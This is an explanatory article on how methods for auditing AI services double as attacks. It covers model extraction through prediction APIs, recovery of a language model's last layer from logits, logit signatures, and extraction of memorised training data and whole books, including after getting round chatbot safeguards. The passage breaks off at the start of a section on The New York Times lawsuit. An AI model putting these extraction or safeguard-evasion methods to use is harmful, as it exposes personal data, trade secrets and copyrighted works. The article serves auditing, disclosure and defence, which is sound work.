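# When tools for auditing AI models can also be used to attack AI services

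## What outside testing of AI services involves and why it can serve a thief

Outside testing of an AI service is testing by people who do not work for its provider, the company that runs the model and sells access to it. The testers may be academics, journalists, regulators, authors who suspect that a company trained a model on their books, or customers who want to know what they are paying for. Few of them have direct access to the model, so they send it questions through the provider's service and draw conclusions from the answers. Many of their methods come from computer security, where researchers first described them as attacks. A thief can still use the same questions to copy a product, expose private data or uncover a trade secret.

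Without outside tests, AI companies "grade their own homework", as Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) puts it. Developers advertise their models as safe based on internal tests that nobody else can reproduce, and their terms of service often forbid the research that would check those claims.

### How a language model works, and what its API shows

A language model predicts text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary: 32,000 of them for Meta's LLaMA and about 100,000 for OpenAI's GPT-4, according to Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Given some text, the model computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. Engineers call these scores logits, and a higher score means a likelier next token. A function called softmax turns the scores *z* into probabilities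 *p*:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The service picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It repeats this step hundreds of times to produce a long answer.

The model computes the scores from its weights, also called parameters. A large model has billions of them. To set them, the developer trains the model on an enormous body of text, the training data, repeatedly adjusting the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. In the process, the model memorises some passages word for word. Companies have reasons to guard both the weights and the training data, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the provider, and the training data may contain private or copyrighted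 material. Carlini and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google withheld even the models' size and architecture from their technical reports on GPT-4 and PaLM-2.

Customers reach the model through an API, the interface that carries a program's requests to the provider and returns the answers. Every answer includes the generated text, and some APIs add log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. The difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the raw scores the model gave those tokens, so customers learn a little about the model's internal calculations. The provider keeps the weights, the training data and the complete list of scores. Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial model whose API returned that list. Many providers also hide the reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer, or show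 only a summary. Providers reveal some other information unintentionally, such as how long a reply took and the size of the encrypted message that carried it.

Someone who can see only a system's inputs and outputs has black-box access, and an audit done with that access is a black-box audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this much access, because outputs, unlike a company's description, are evidence about the system people actually use. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that this minimum is not enough for a rigorous audit. The two papers can both be right, but the dispute makes little practical difference to most outsiders, who have only black-box access.

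### What an auditor and an attacker each want

Model extraction means recovering a model's parameters, architecture or abilities by querying it. An auditor may want to check a company's claims about its model's size, or to build a local copy that is easier to inspect. An attacker wants to use the model without paying for it. Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, copies abilities without recovering the original weights. Training-data extraction recovers text that the model memorised. An auditor uses it to measure how much personal information the model leaks, while an attacker uses it to obtain that information.

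Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. Training lowers a model's error on the texts it learned from, so an unusually low error on a passage suggests that the model was trained on it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists this simple check among the most efficient and widely used forms of the test. A novelist could use it to find out whether a company trained a model on her book. The same test could reveal a named person's diagnosis if someone ran it on a model trained on the records of patients with a rare disease.

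A side channel leaks information through timing, message size or other by-products of a service. An attacker on the network may be able to use the leak to work out what users are discussing with a chatbot, so an auditor measures it to find out whether this is possible. NIST also cites researchers who recovered simple neural networks from the electromagnetic emissions of the hardware, though a customer using an API can't measure those.

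Fingerprinting identifies a model, or its descent from another model, by characteristic features of its outputs or weights. Customers can use it to check that a reseller is not passing off a cheap model as an expensive one, and developers can use it to look for unauthorised copies of their own models. Attackers can use it to find out which model a product runs on, then practise on the same model elsewhere. NIST describes how attacks built on one model often work on another as well.

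### The first demonstration against commercial services

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, were the first to demonstrate model extraction on commercial services. At the time, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a smaller company, BigML, let a customer upload a table of data, trained a model on it and answered queries about new cases, such as whether a loan applicant was a good risk. BigML let a model's owner charge other users for each prediction, and Google offered the same arrangement at a minimum of 50 cents per thousand queries.

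All four services returned a confidence value with each prediction, in Amazon's case to 16 significant digits. That precision was the weakness. Amazon used logistic regression, in which the confidence *p* depends on the *d* facts about a case, *x*, through *d* weights, *w*, and a constant, *β*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*x* + *β*)))

This rearranges to ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*·*x* + *β*. Each answer therefore gives one linear equation in the unknown weights, and *d* + 1 answers are generally enough to solve for all *d* + 1 unknowns. BigML's models were decision trees, which sort a case through a series of branching questions, so there was no such equation to solve. But the confidence values differed enough between the ends of the branches that the team could use them as labels and map the tree.

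Copying a model trained on handwritten digits on Amazon took 650 queries, 70 seconds and seven cents. Copying a model trained on census data took 1,485 queries and 15 cents. On BigML, copying a credit-risk decision tree took 1,150 queries and about ten and a half minutes, most of it spent waiting for replies. The Amazon copies agreed with the originals on every input the team tried, and the BigML copy reproduced the tree's branches exactly.

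The natural defence is to return the prediction without the confidence. When Tramèr and colleagues tested this, their copies still matched the originals on more than 99% of inputs for several kinds of model, but needed up to 100 times as many queries. Rounding the confidence to four or five decimal places did nothing to stop the equation-solving, and rounding to two or three only weakened it. Withholding information may still protect some models by making them too expensive to copy. Small neural networks took 108,200 queries on average to copy when the service returned only labels, and the team doubted that this would still be cheaper than paying to use the service honestly.

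Besides free predictions, Tramèr and colleagues considered two other motives for copying a model. One was to recover private data. In a local experiment with a face-recognition model trained on 40 people, they copied the model and used the copy to reconstruct recognisable pictures of all 40. This took about 41,000 queries, against some 800,000 for reconstructing the faces directly through the interface. The other motive was evasion, since a spammer who has a copy of a spam filter can practise on it. This has a documented counterpart outside the laboratory. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) reports that, as of September 2022, the US National Vulnerability Database appeared to hold only one entry about a flaw in a machine-learning model, which involved using model extraction to get past the email filter of the security company Proofpoint.

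The algebraic method from 2016 does not extend to modern language models. Carlini and colleagues list the obstacles to the more powerful methods that followed: production models are orders of magnitude larger, contain components those methods cannot handle, and return outputs with limited precision. NIST adds theoretical results showing that exact recovery of a model is impossible and that making even a functionally equivalent copy is generally computationally prohibitive. An outsider can still recover part of a model or build an imitation of it.

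### Why the queries can be identical

A dual-use method serves both a legitimate end and a harmful one without being changed. Tramèr and colleagues point out that other researchers had already used closely related techniques to interpret complicated neural networks and to compress them into smaller ones, without harming anyone. Privacy research goes further by using the attack itself as the test, since a milder test would not give the same measurement. NIST explains that auditors assess how well a training method protects personal data by mounting privacy attacks on the resulting model and measuring how far they succeed.

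Requests to an AI service don't record why the customer sent them, so the provider sees little in the traffic that separates an audit from a theft. The most obvious difference is purpose, but that is also the easiest to fake. The number of queries is a better clue, because an auditor estimating an error rate can stop once the estimate is steady, while someone distilling a model wants as many answers as possible. Even so, 650 queries were enough to copy one of the Amazon models completely, and a careful audit can easily need more.

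Permission also helps, whether the provider grants it or the tester owns the target. Tramèr's team attacked only models it had trained in its own accounts, and it bypassed no login or access control. But if permission were the only criterion, each company could choose its own examiners. It also matters whose secrets are exposed. The 2016 experiments on Amazon and BigML exposed the experimenters' own secrets, whereas an attack on a hospital's model would expose those of patients who had no say in it. What the tester does with the results matters as well, since publishing an error rate differs from selling the copied model, even if both began with the same file of answers.

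Of these features, a provider can measure scale directly and permission only in part, so its automatic defences rely on the volume and pattern of queries. NIST warns that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get around limits on queries. A university group working from one account in its own name usually cannot or will not do so, which means that limits meant to stop thieves may restrict auditors more.

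### Coordinated disclosure, and why a model is hard to patch

Tramèr and colleagues told the affected services about their results in February 2016 and published later that year. The custom of telling vendors before publishing comes from software security. In the original form of coordinated disclosure, whoever found a flaw reported it privately to the vendor, and the vendor decided when to tell the public, on the reasoning that any earlier announcement would expose users to attack. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, reports that its researchers had worked this way for over a decade with poor results. Vendors took more than six months to fix many flaws and never fixed some. Meanwhile, attackers were finding many of the same flaws on their own.

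Google set up Project Zero in 2014, according to Security Magazine's *Google Announces Project Zero's Full 90-Day Disclosure Policy*. The team gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw it reports. It publishes the technical details 30 days after the fix if the vendor meets that deadline, and otherwise on day 90, with up to 14 days' grace for a patch that is nearly ready. By late July 2025, vendors had met the deadline for 95.5% of 2,131 flaws. The team has granted longer extensions in only ten cases, including the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, which took 216 days. Willis (2025) announced a trial policy under which Project Zero also tells the public, about a week after reporting a flaw, that a report exists. The 90-day deadline is unchanged.

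AI researchers have borrowed the 90-day interval. The post *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* describes a "standard 90 day disclosure period" between sending OpenAI a draft on August 30, 2023, and publishing on November 28. Researchers who use this deadline assume that the vendor will have a fix to release, which may not be true.

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) distinguishes a fix, which removes the faulty code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which reduces the harm but leaves the code in place. An engineer can usually find and rewrite the faulty lines in an ordinary program, but a model has no such lines because its behaviour comes from billions of weights acting together. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), a study of industry practice, found no clear guidelines for patching a vulnerable model and no clear way to confirm that the patch removed the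 weakness without making the model perform worse. When users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, the company took it offline.

*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* makes the same distinction between an exploit and the underlying vulnerability. A filter can block one trick for making a chatbot recite its training data, but the memorised text is still in the weights, where a different trick may reach it. Some flaws may have no full remedy. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argued that this may be true of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that a model will process. Programmers solved a similar problem in databases by strictly separating instructions from data. A language model has no such separation to enforce, because it only predicts the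 next token.

Reporting is also harder. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, write that a problem in a model is harder to confirm than a software bug is to reproduce, because a model's predictions come without a causal explanation. The same flaw may also appear in dozens of products built on one model, but the person who found it reports it to only one company. FLARE-AI, a reporting platform, can send one standard report to developers, government agencies and the coordinators who already handle software flaws, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* (July 2026).

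A provider that cannot quickly repair a model can still change its API. Tramèr and colleagues described withholding confidence values as a simple step, provided that honest applications could manage without them. Withholding these values from thieves also withholds them from auditors who rely on them.

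## Recovering one layer of ChatGPT and PaLM-2

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues published the first attack to extract precise internal information from commercial language models. These models were much larger than the ones Tramèr's team had copied on Amazon and BigML eight years earlier. Nine of the 14 authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI. The attack recovered a model's last layer, which turns its internal calculations into a score for each token. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 were vulnerable, and both companies narrowed their APIs in response.

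### Why scores reveal a model's width

By the time a text has passed through every layer but the last, the model has reduced it to a list of numbers called the hidden vector, *h*. The last layer multiplies this vector by a table of weights, *W*, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is the full list of scores, *z*:

*z* = *W* *h*

The length of the hidden vector, called the model's hidden width, is much smaller than the vocabulary size. The versions of LLaMA that Carlini and colleagues cite have widths from 4,096 to 8,192. A LLaMA model's 32,000 scores therefore all depend on a few thousand numbers, so they can't vary independently.

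Suppose a model had a vocabulary of only five tokens, A to E, and a hidden width of two. Call the two hidden numbers *a* and *b*, and suppose the weights give the tokens scores of *a*, *b*, *a* + *b*, 2*a* − *b* and *a* − *b*. Three texts might then produce these scores:

| Text | Hidden vector (secret) | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3, 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Second | 1, 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
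| Third | 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

An outsider who sees only the scores can work out that the third row equals the first row plus twice the second. Any further row would also be a combination of the first two. The rows therefore fill only two dimensions, whereas rows of five freely varying scores would fill five. This number of dimensions, called the rank, is the hidden width.

The outsider can also work out most of the layer from the rows. C's score is the sum of A's and B's for any text because of the layer's weights. But the outsider can't tell how the model scales or arranges its hidden numbers. If the developer doubled every weight that multiplies *a* and halved *a*, all five scores would stay the same. Carlini and colleagues proved that some ambiguity of this kind is unavoidable for a transformer, the design behind most language models, so their copy of a layer matches the original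 only after a correction for this ambiguity. Large commercial models often store each weight in just four or eight bits. This might in principle rule out all but one of the possible versions of the layer, but finding the right one is computationally hard in general.

### What the attack recovered, and where it stops

The team first tested the method on six open models, whose widths are public. Its estimates for five of them were correct or off by one. For GPT-2 Small, whose hidden vector has 768 dimensions, it estimated 757. The team then found that the model uses only 757 of those dimensions, so the estimate arguably describes the model better than the published width does.

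The team then measured five OpenAI models that were on sale on January 1, 2024. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right.

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| Babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| Babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
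| GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Ada and Babbage are small GPT-3 models whose widths nobody had publicly confirmed. They were the only two models whose last layer the team recovered and compared with the original, at a total cost of $16. After the correction, the typical error in a weight was 0.0005 for Ada and 0.0007 for Babbage. In the team's tests on open models, a layer filled with random starting values was off by about 0.02, roughly 30 to 40 times as much. The team also measured the width of GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, but did not recover its last layer, to keep the weights secure. It estimated that recovering the layer would cost under $2,000 for the instruct version, and the chat version would have cost about four times as much.

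One layer is a small part of a model. In the smallest LLaMA, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, the last layer holds about 131 million of roughly 7 billion weights, or less than 2%. A competitor can still learn something from the width, because wider models usually have more parameters in total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer itself. They left open whether attacks like theirs endanger a company more than distillation does.

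The method works only on the last layer because it depends on plain multiplication. Earlier layers also apply nonlinear functions, for which doubling the input does not generally double the output, so the rows of scores can't be traced back through them with simple sums like those in the five-token example. Carlini and colleagues wrote that even one nonlinear function breaks the attack, and they doubted that any direct extension of it could recover a whole model.

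### From an idea in 2020 to publication in 2024

Carlini and colleagues had the idea for the attack in 2020 but saw nothing interesting to do with it. In October 2023 they realised it would work on the APIs of services such as ChatGPT, and in November they built a proof of concept. In December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable. They also told several popular services that were not vulnerable to this exact attack, in case a variant worked there.

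The team got OpenAI's permission before extracting anything from the company's models. It had advance permission for no other commercial models, so the paper contains no measurements of PaLM-2. Tramèr's group trained its own target models in 2016, but nobody outside OpenAI can train a private copy of GPT-3.5-turbo to practise on. An auditor who wants to repeat this work on a current model must get the provider's consent or risk breaking its terms.

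Google changed its API after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. The team published its paper later that month. At OpenAI's request, it left out the widths of the two GPT-3.5-turbo models, and it destroyed the data from the attack. It published the widths of Ada, Babbage and Babbage-002 because OpenAI had since deprecated those models and the team considered the numbers harmless. The same reasoning may now apply to at least one of the withheld widths, since OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its chat interface, lists September 28, 2026, as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5-turbo-1106.

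The case for publishing was unusually strong. Carlini and colleagues argued that the flaw existed whether or not they reported it, and that malicious actors would probably find it because it was so simple. By then, a second research group had found it independently.

### The same mathematics as a tool for customers

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) used the same fact about the last layer in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. In February 2024, before OpenAI's change, they collected nearly 6,000 lists of probabilities from a slightly later version of GPT-3.5-turbo. The lists appeared to span between 4,600 and 4,650 dimensions. They thought this was an overestimate, because faulty outputs would add false dimensions, and guessed that the true width was 4,096, a power of two. They inferred from this width that the model probably had around 7 billion active parameters,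 like other models of the same width.

The guessed width is less certain than the measurement behind it, because developers often choose powers of two but not always. Babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, and two versions of LLaMA have widths of 5,120 and 6,656. The measurement supports an upper limit of about 4,650, and the estimated parameter count rests on the guessed width. Even so, the group had published an estimate of the kind of number that OpenAI had asked Carlini's team to keep secret.

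Finlayson and colleagues wanted customers to be able to use the method. The set of score lists that a model can produce is almost unique, so it can serve as the model's signature. In a test on Pythia-70m, a small open model whose developers had released copies from many stages of its training, a list of scores from one stage matched that stage but not the one before or after it. A customer who measured a commercial model regularly could detect changes the provider had not announced. If the scores for a given text changed but the signature stayed the same, the provider had probably altered the model's hidden instructions or retrained only part of it. A new signature would suggest that the provider had retrained the whole model.

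The same check could catch a company secretly selling access to an open model whose licence forbids commercial use. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledged that the company could escape detection by retraining the model slightly. They demonstrated the signature only on open models, so regular monitoring of a commercial service remained a proposal.

The two papers recommend nearly opposite responses to the same leak. Carlini and colleagues treated it as a vulnerability and helped the companies restrict it. Finlayson and colleagues called it a feature that providers might choose to keep, because customers can trust a company more if they can check what it is serving. They argued that knowing the width does not let a competitor rebuild the last layer in full or improve its own model. Full lists of scores also make it cheaper to imitate a model or reconstruct a hidden prompt, but they considered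 this harm minor because both threats were already known. This is the weakest part of their argument, because a known attack does more damage when it becomes cheaper, and Carlini's results show that such work can be cheap.

### What the restrictions cost

Carlini's attack relied on two features of the API, log-probabilities and logit bias. Logit bias lets a customer raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens before the model picks one. Developers use it to block unwanted words or to keep an answer within a fixed set of options. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, and Carlini and colleagues reported that this was enough to protect it from the attack.

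Carlini and colleagues found a drawback in each defence they considered. Removing logit bias would break legitimate applications, and adding noise to the scores would make them less useful. Limiting the number of logit-bias queries would require the provider to pool records of what all its customers asked, which is a privacy risk. A provider could also add decoy dimensions to a finished model, as the team did to make GPT-2 Small appear 1,024 dimensions wide instead of 768. But the decoys would mislead an auditor checking a company's claims about its model as effectively as they would mislead a thief.

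OpenAI and Google limited requests that combined log-probabilities with logit bias. The attack was still possible under this restriction, but it cost about ten times as much. At that rate, recovering the layer of GPT-3.5-turbo would have cost roughly $20,000 to $80,000 instead of $2,000 to $8,000. A rival company could easily afford that, but most university groups could not. Finlayson and colleagues added that much of the expense comes from a one-off step, and that anyone who completed it could share the result.

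Customers seem to have discovered OpenAI's change when their programs stopped working. In the developer forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, a user worked out that logit bias still influenced the model's choice of words but no longer affected the log-probabilities that the API returned. The user had relied on the old behaviour to compare the probabilities of a chosen set of tokens. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists the addition of log-probabilities to the chat interface on December 15, 2023, but its March 2024 entries do not mention the restriction. OpenAI did expand access in one way, according to a user in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, by having the API return the 20 most likely tokens at each step instead of five.

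Twenty tokens are enough for many purposes, but audits often concern unlikely answers. Suppose a safety tester wants to know how often a model starts its reply to a certain question with a particular word, and the true rate is one in a thousand. Previously, the tester could obtain that probability directly, even for a word far down the list. Now, if the word is outside the top 20, the tester has to ask the question repeatedly and count how often the word appears. Estimating the rate to within a fifth of its value, with 95% confidence, takes about 96,000 answers. The signature of Finlayson and colleagues also depends on complete lists of scores. Some tests for training data use log-probabilities too, although those of the few most likely tokens may be enough.

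### What the major APIs show in 2026

After the 2024 restriction, OpenAI's customers could still get 20 log-probabilities per token, but many newer models provide none. The reference page for the chat interface still describes log-probabilities and logit bias, with a warning that support varies by model. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove any request for log-probabilities unless they have switched off the model's reasoning. They can do this on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, the two models the guide recommends for complex work, so neither provides log-probabilities.

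Even with reasoning off, access to log-probabilities has been unreliable. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users reported in spring 2026 that GPT-5.1 returned log-probabilities for several candidate tokens, while equivalent requests to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 caused server errors. One user later found that GPT-5.4 was working again but the smaller GPT-5.4 mini was not. An auditor comparing successive models needs the same measurement from each, so such inconsistency can ruin a study halfway through.

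Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which covers programs originally written for OpenAI's interface, lists log-probabilities and logit bias among the settings that its service ignores. On Claude 4.7 and later models, the service also rejects settings that make answers less random than the default, so testers can't use them to get more repeatable results. An undated reply in the developer forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* states that Google's Gemini did not yet return log-probabilities through its OpenAI-compatible interface. The reply does not cover Google's native interface.

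The evidence links only some of these changes to the 2024 attack. Carlini and colleagues document the March 2024 change as a response to their work, but the reason for the later loss of log-probabilities is less clear. A participant in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* noted that OpenAI had not offered them on any reasoning model since o1-preview, released in September 2024. *Using GPT-6* gives no reason for the rule and applies it to two settings that control randomness as well. OpenAI may have had security in mind, or it may have found log-probabilities awkward to provide for models with a hidden reasoning trace.

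A newer argument for caution concerns the privacy of a model's inputs. *What do your logits know?* (2026) tested whether the scores contain information about the input that the user's question did not ask for. Simple classifiers trained on only 100 examples could predict many of these details with better-than-chance accuracy from the top 20 scores. Better than chance is a weak standard, but the experiment used only what an ordinary API might return. A company that passes scores on to its customers could reveal more about a confidential document than the written answer does.

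Finlayson's group has meanwhile tried to make signatures more useful to auditors. Anyone with access to the scores can learn the 2024 signature and then forge outputs that carry it. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2026) uses a second regularity, which Carlini's team had also noticed. Most models rescale the hidden vector to a standard length just before the last layer, so the scores lie on the surface of a many-dimensional ellipse. As far as anyone knows, a forger would first have to work out the ellipse, and the time needed grows with the sixth power of the width. The group worked out the ellipse for a tiny model with a width of 64, but the same calculation at a width of 4,096 would take about 69 billion times as long.

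Under their proposal, a provider would give the details of the ellipse to a trusted third party, which could then confirm that an output came from the promised model without seeing the rest of the weights. This would restore one of the checks auditors lost without exposing the model to theft, but it requires log-probabilities. In an April 2026 lecture at the University of Southern California, *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models*, Finlayson (2026) included mandatory disclosure of token probabilities among the proposals that students could debate in a mock legislature.

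## Drawing memorised text out of commercial chatbots

Training-data extraction needs only the text of a model's answers, so it still works on services that no longer return log-probabilities. Since 2023, researchers have used it to obtain people's contact details from ChatGPT and nearly all of a Harry Potter novel from Anthropic's Claude.

A recovered passage can be several kinds of evidence at once. If it contains someone's phone number, that person has suffered a privacy breach, however short the passage. The same output shows a safety tester that the provider's safeguards failed. If the passage matches a novel or a newspaper article, it is evidence that the company copied that work. Length matters much more for showing copying, because two writers can easily arrive at the same six words by chance.

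### How researchers measure memorisation

Researchers usually say that a model has memorised a passage if some prompt makes it reproduce the passage word for word. In the standard test, they take 100 tokens from the training data, give the model the first half and check whether it produces the second half exactly. Memorisation found this way is called "discoverable", and by this measure many models have memorised roughly 1% of their training data. The test suits developers better than outsiders, who rarely have the training data. It also works poorly on chatbots, which tend to reply to a fragment instead of continuing it.

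Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, measured "extractable" memorisation, meaning memorised text that someone without the training data can get out of a model. Recited text is hard to tell from new text, so the team counted only matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 38 words. To choose that length, it looked for overlaps involving news articles too recent to be in the largest training datasets. Apart from direct quotations, no overlap was longer than 25 tokens, so the team doubled that number to be safe.

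Nine of the models the team tested had public training data, which the team could search directly. Between 0.16% and 1.4% of the tokens these models produced belonged to memorised passages. The two tests for memorisation overlap only partly. Of about 5,000 test passages that one model, GPT-Neo, had memorised according to the standard "discoverable" test, the team extracted 1,799 without using the training data. It also extracted 618 passages that the discoverable test had missed. A low score on either test is therefore weak evidence that a model has memorised little.

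For models with secret training data, the team combined four public collections of web text into a nine-terabyte archive as a substitute. If a model produced a long passage that was also in the archive, the passage was almost certainly in its training data. The team could not detect memorised text that was missing from the archive, so its figures for these models are minimums. Larger models produced more memorised text, with a rate of 0.29% for a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters and 0.79% for one with 65 billion.

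### Ten thousand passages from ChatGPT for $200

ChatGPT at first seemed to be an exception. Nasr and colleagues collected 50 million tokens from its GPT-3.5-turbo model, and only 0.02% belonged to passages in the archive. The rate for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a presumably comparable model without the chat format, was 0.85%. An auditor relying on these figures alone might have concluded that training the model to act as a helpful assistant had stopped it from reciting memorised text.

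The team then found an unusual request that made ChatGPT drop its conversational style and produce miscellaneous text, some of it copied from the training data. Memorised text appeared about 150 times as often as before. Training ChatGPT as an assistant had changed its behaviour but had not removed the memorised text from its weights.

With $200 worth of queries, the team recovered more than 10,000 different passages. The longest, a website's terms of service, was over 4,000 characters long. Others included paragraphs from novels, complete poems, the abstract of a paper in *Nature* and a bitcoin address. The passages also included personal information about dozens of people, such as an email signature with contact details. More than 93% of the passages turned up only once, which suggests that many more remained, since repeats would be more common if the team had already found most of them.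 The team estimated statistically that the total was over ten times what it had recovered.

Nasr and colleagues discovered the flaw on July 11, 2023, about seven weeks before they reported it to OpenAI. In early August, several other people found the same odd behaviour, and at least one posted about it, without realising that the output was training data. Keeping the flaw secret for 90 days after the report could therefore give users only limited protection. The team found no other commercial model on which the trick worked.

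OpenAI said publicly that it was dealing with verbatim copying, which it called a "rare bug" in January 2024, according to Metz (2024), in *OpenAI accuses New York Times of ‘not telling the full story’*. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) mentions, without giving a date, that OpenAI also added a filter to block the recitation of protected books and news articles.

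### Whole books from four commercial models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, asked whether such safeguards would stop someone from recovering a long copyrighted work. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They gave each model a short passage from the beginning of a book and measured how much of the rest it could produce. Gemini and Grok continued the text when asked, but the team first had to overcome the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1.

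Eleven of the 13 books were in copyright in the United States: two Harry Potter novels, *1984*, *The Hobbit*, *The Catcher in the Rye*, *A Game of Thrones*, *Beloved*, *The Da Vinci Code*, *The Hunger Games*, *Catch-22* and *The Duchess War*. The other two, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, were in the public domain. The team chose most of them because an earlier study had found that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, had memorised them heavily. As a control, the team also tried *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published on July 31, 2025, too late to be in any of the four models' training data. None of the models could continue it.

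The 50-token rule works for short passages but says little about how much of a novel a model has reproduced. An exact comparison of the whole book would be too strict, because one wrong word would count as failure. Ahmed and colleagues therefore used near-verbatim recall, the share of a book's words that the model reproduces in order within long, nearly exact passages:

near-verbatim recall = matched words in long passages / words in the book

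A program first finds every exact match between the book and the output. It joins matches that are no more than two words apart and discards any result shorter than 20 words, not counting the words in the gaps. It then joins any remaining matches that are no more than ten words apart and discards any result shorter than 100 words, again not counting the gaps.

Suppose a model tries to recite a 1,000-word story and produces the following before it stops:

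| Part of the output, in order | Length in words |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 90 |
| Wrong word | 1 |
| Exact match | 60 |
| Wrong words | 8 |
| Exact match | 40 |
| Passage of the model's own | 300 |
| Exact match | 70 |

The program first joins the 90-word and 60-word matches, because only one word separates them. In the second round it adds the 40-word match, which makes a passage of 190 matched words. The last match is too far away to join and too short to count alone. The near-verbatim recall is therefore 190 / 1,000, or 19%, although 260 words matched.

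The measure is strict because the team couldn't inspect the training data, so it could only show that a model had memorised a book by extracting passages too long to match by coincidence. Membership inference can flag a text as likely training data without recovering any of it, but a thousand words reproduced from a book are much stronger evidence.

For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the best single runs gave these results:

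| Model | Had to overcome safeguards | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage, in words | Cost of producing the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Claude also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, and at least 32% of three other books. But most of the experiments recovered 10% or less of a book, and no model reproduced more than the opening of *The Duchess War*. Even a small percentage of a long book can be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok reproduced was about 3,700 words.

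The 4.0% extracted from GPT-4.1 was about 3,200 words, all from the first chapter. The model then refused to continue, but that doesn't show it hadn't memorised the rest of the book. When the team started from later chapters, they found memorised text that the main experiment had missed.

The table is a poor guide to which model leaks most, because the team adjusted the settings separately for each model and reported the run that recovered the most text. The team itself warned against reading the results as a ranking. The choice of books also pushes the figures up. Nasr and colleagues found that passages with many copies in the training data are easier to extract, and few novels have as many copies online as Harry Potter. The 95.8% is therefore very weak evidence of how much Claude had memorised of an obscure novel.

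Extracting memorised text is also an impractical way to avoid paying for a book. Producing *The Hobbit* with Claude cost $134.87, far more than a paperback. Even the version of *The Great Gatsby* that scored 97.5% had long stretches of repeated text. The models also produced a good deal of writing that borrowed a book's plot and characters in different words. The measure doesn't count this writing, though it might matter to a copyright lawyer.

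### What the four companies did with the warning

Ahmed and colleagues notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI on September 9, 2025, and said they would publish after 90 days. They report that all but xAI acknowledged the notice. On November 29 they noticed that Anthropic no longer offered the Claude 3.7 Sonnet series in its chat interface. They don't attribute this to their warning, and providers often retire older models anyway. When the 90 days ended on December 9, the method still worked on some systems.

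The researchers published in January 2026 anyway. Carlini's team had been able to wait for OpenAI and Google to change their APIs, but no API change would remove a book from a model. A company could retrain the model without the book, which is expensive, or improve its filters and refusals, which may fail again. Waiting longer would have kept the finding from authors and courts with no assurance of a fix. To limit the harm, the researchers released full comparisons only for Claude's versions of the two public-domain books and did not redistribute long passages from the copyrighted ones.

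### OpenAI's charge that The New York Times hacked ChatGPT

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on December 27, 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to build their products. Exhibit J to the complaint contained examples of GPT-4 producing Times articles almost word for word.

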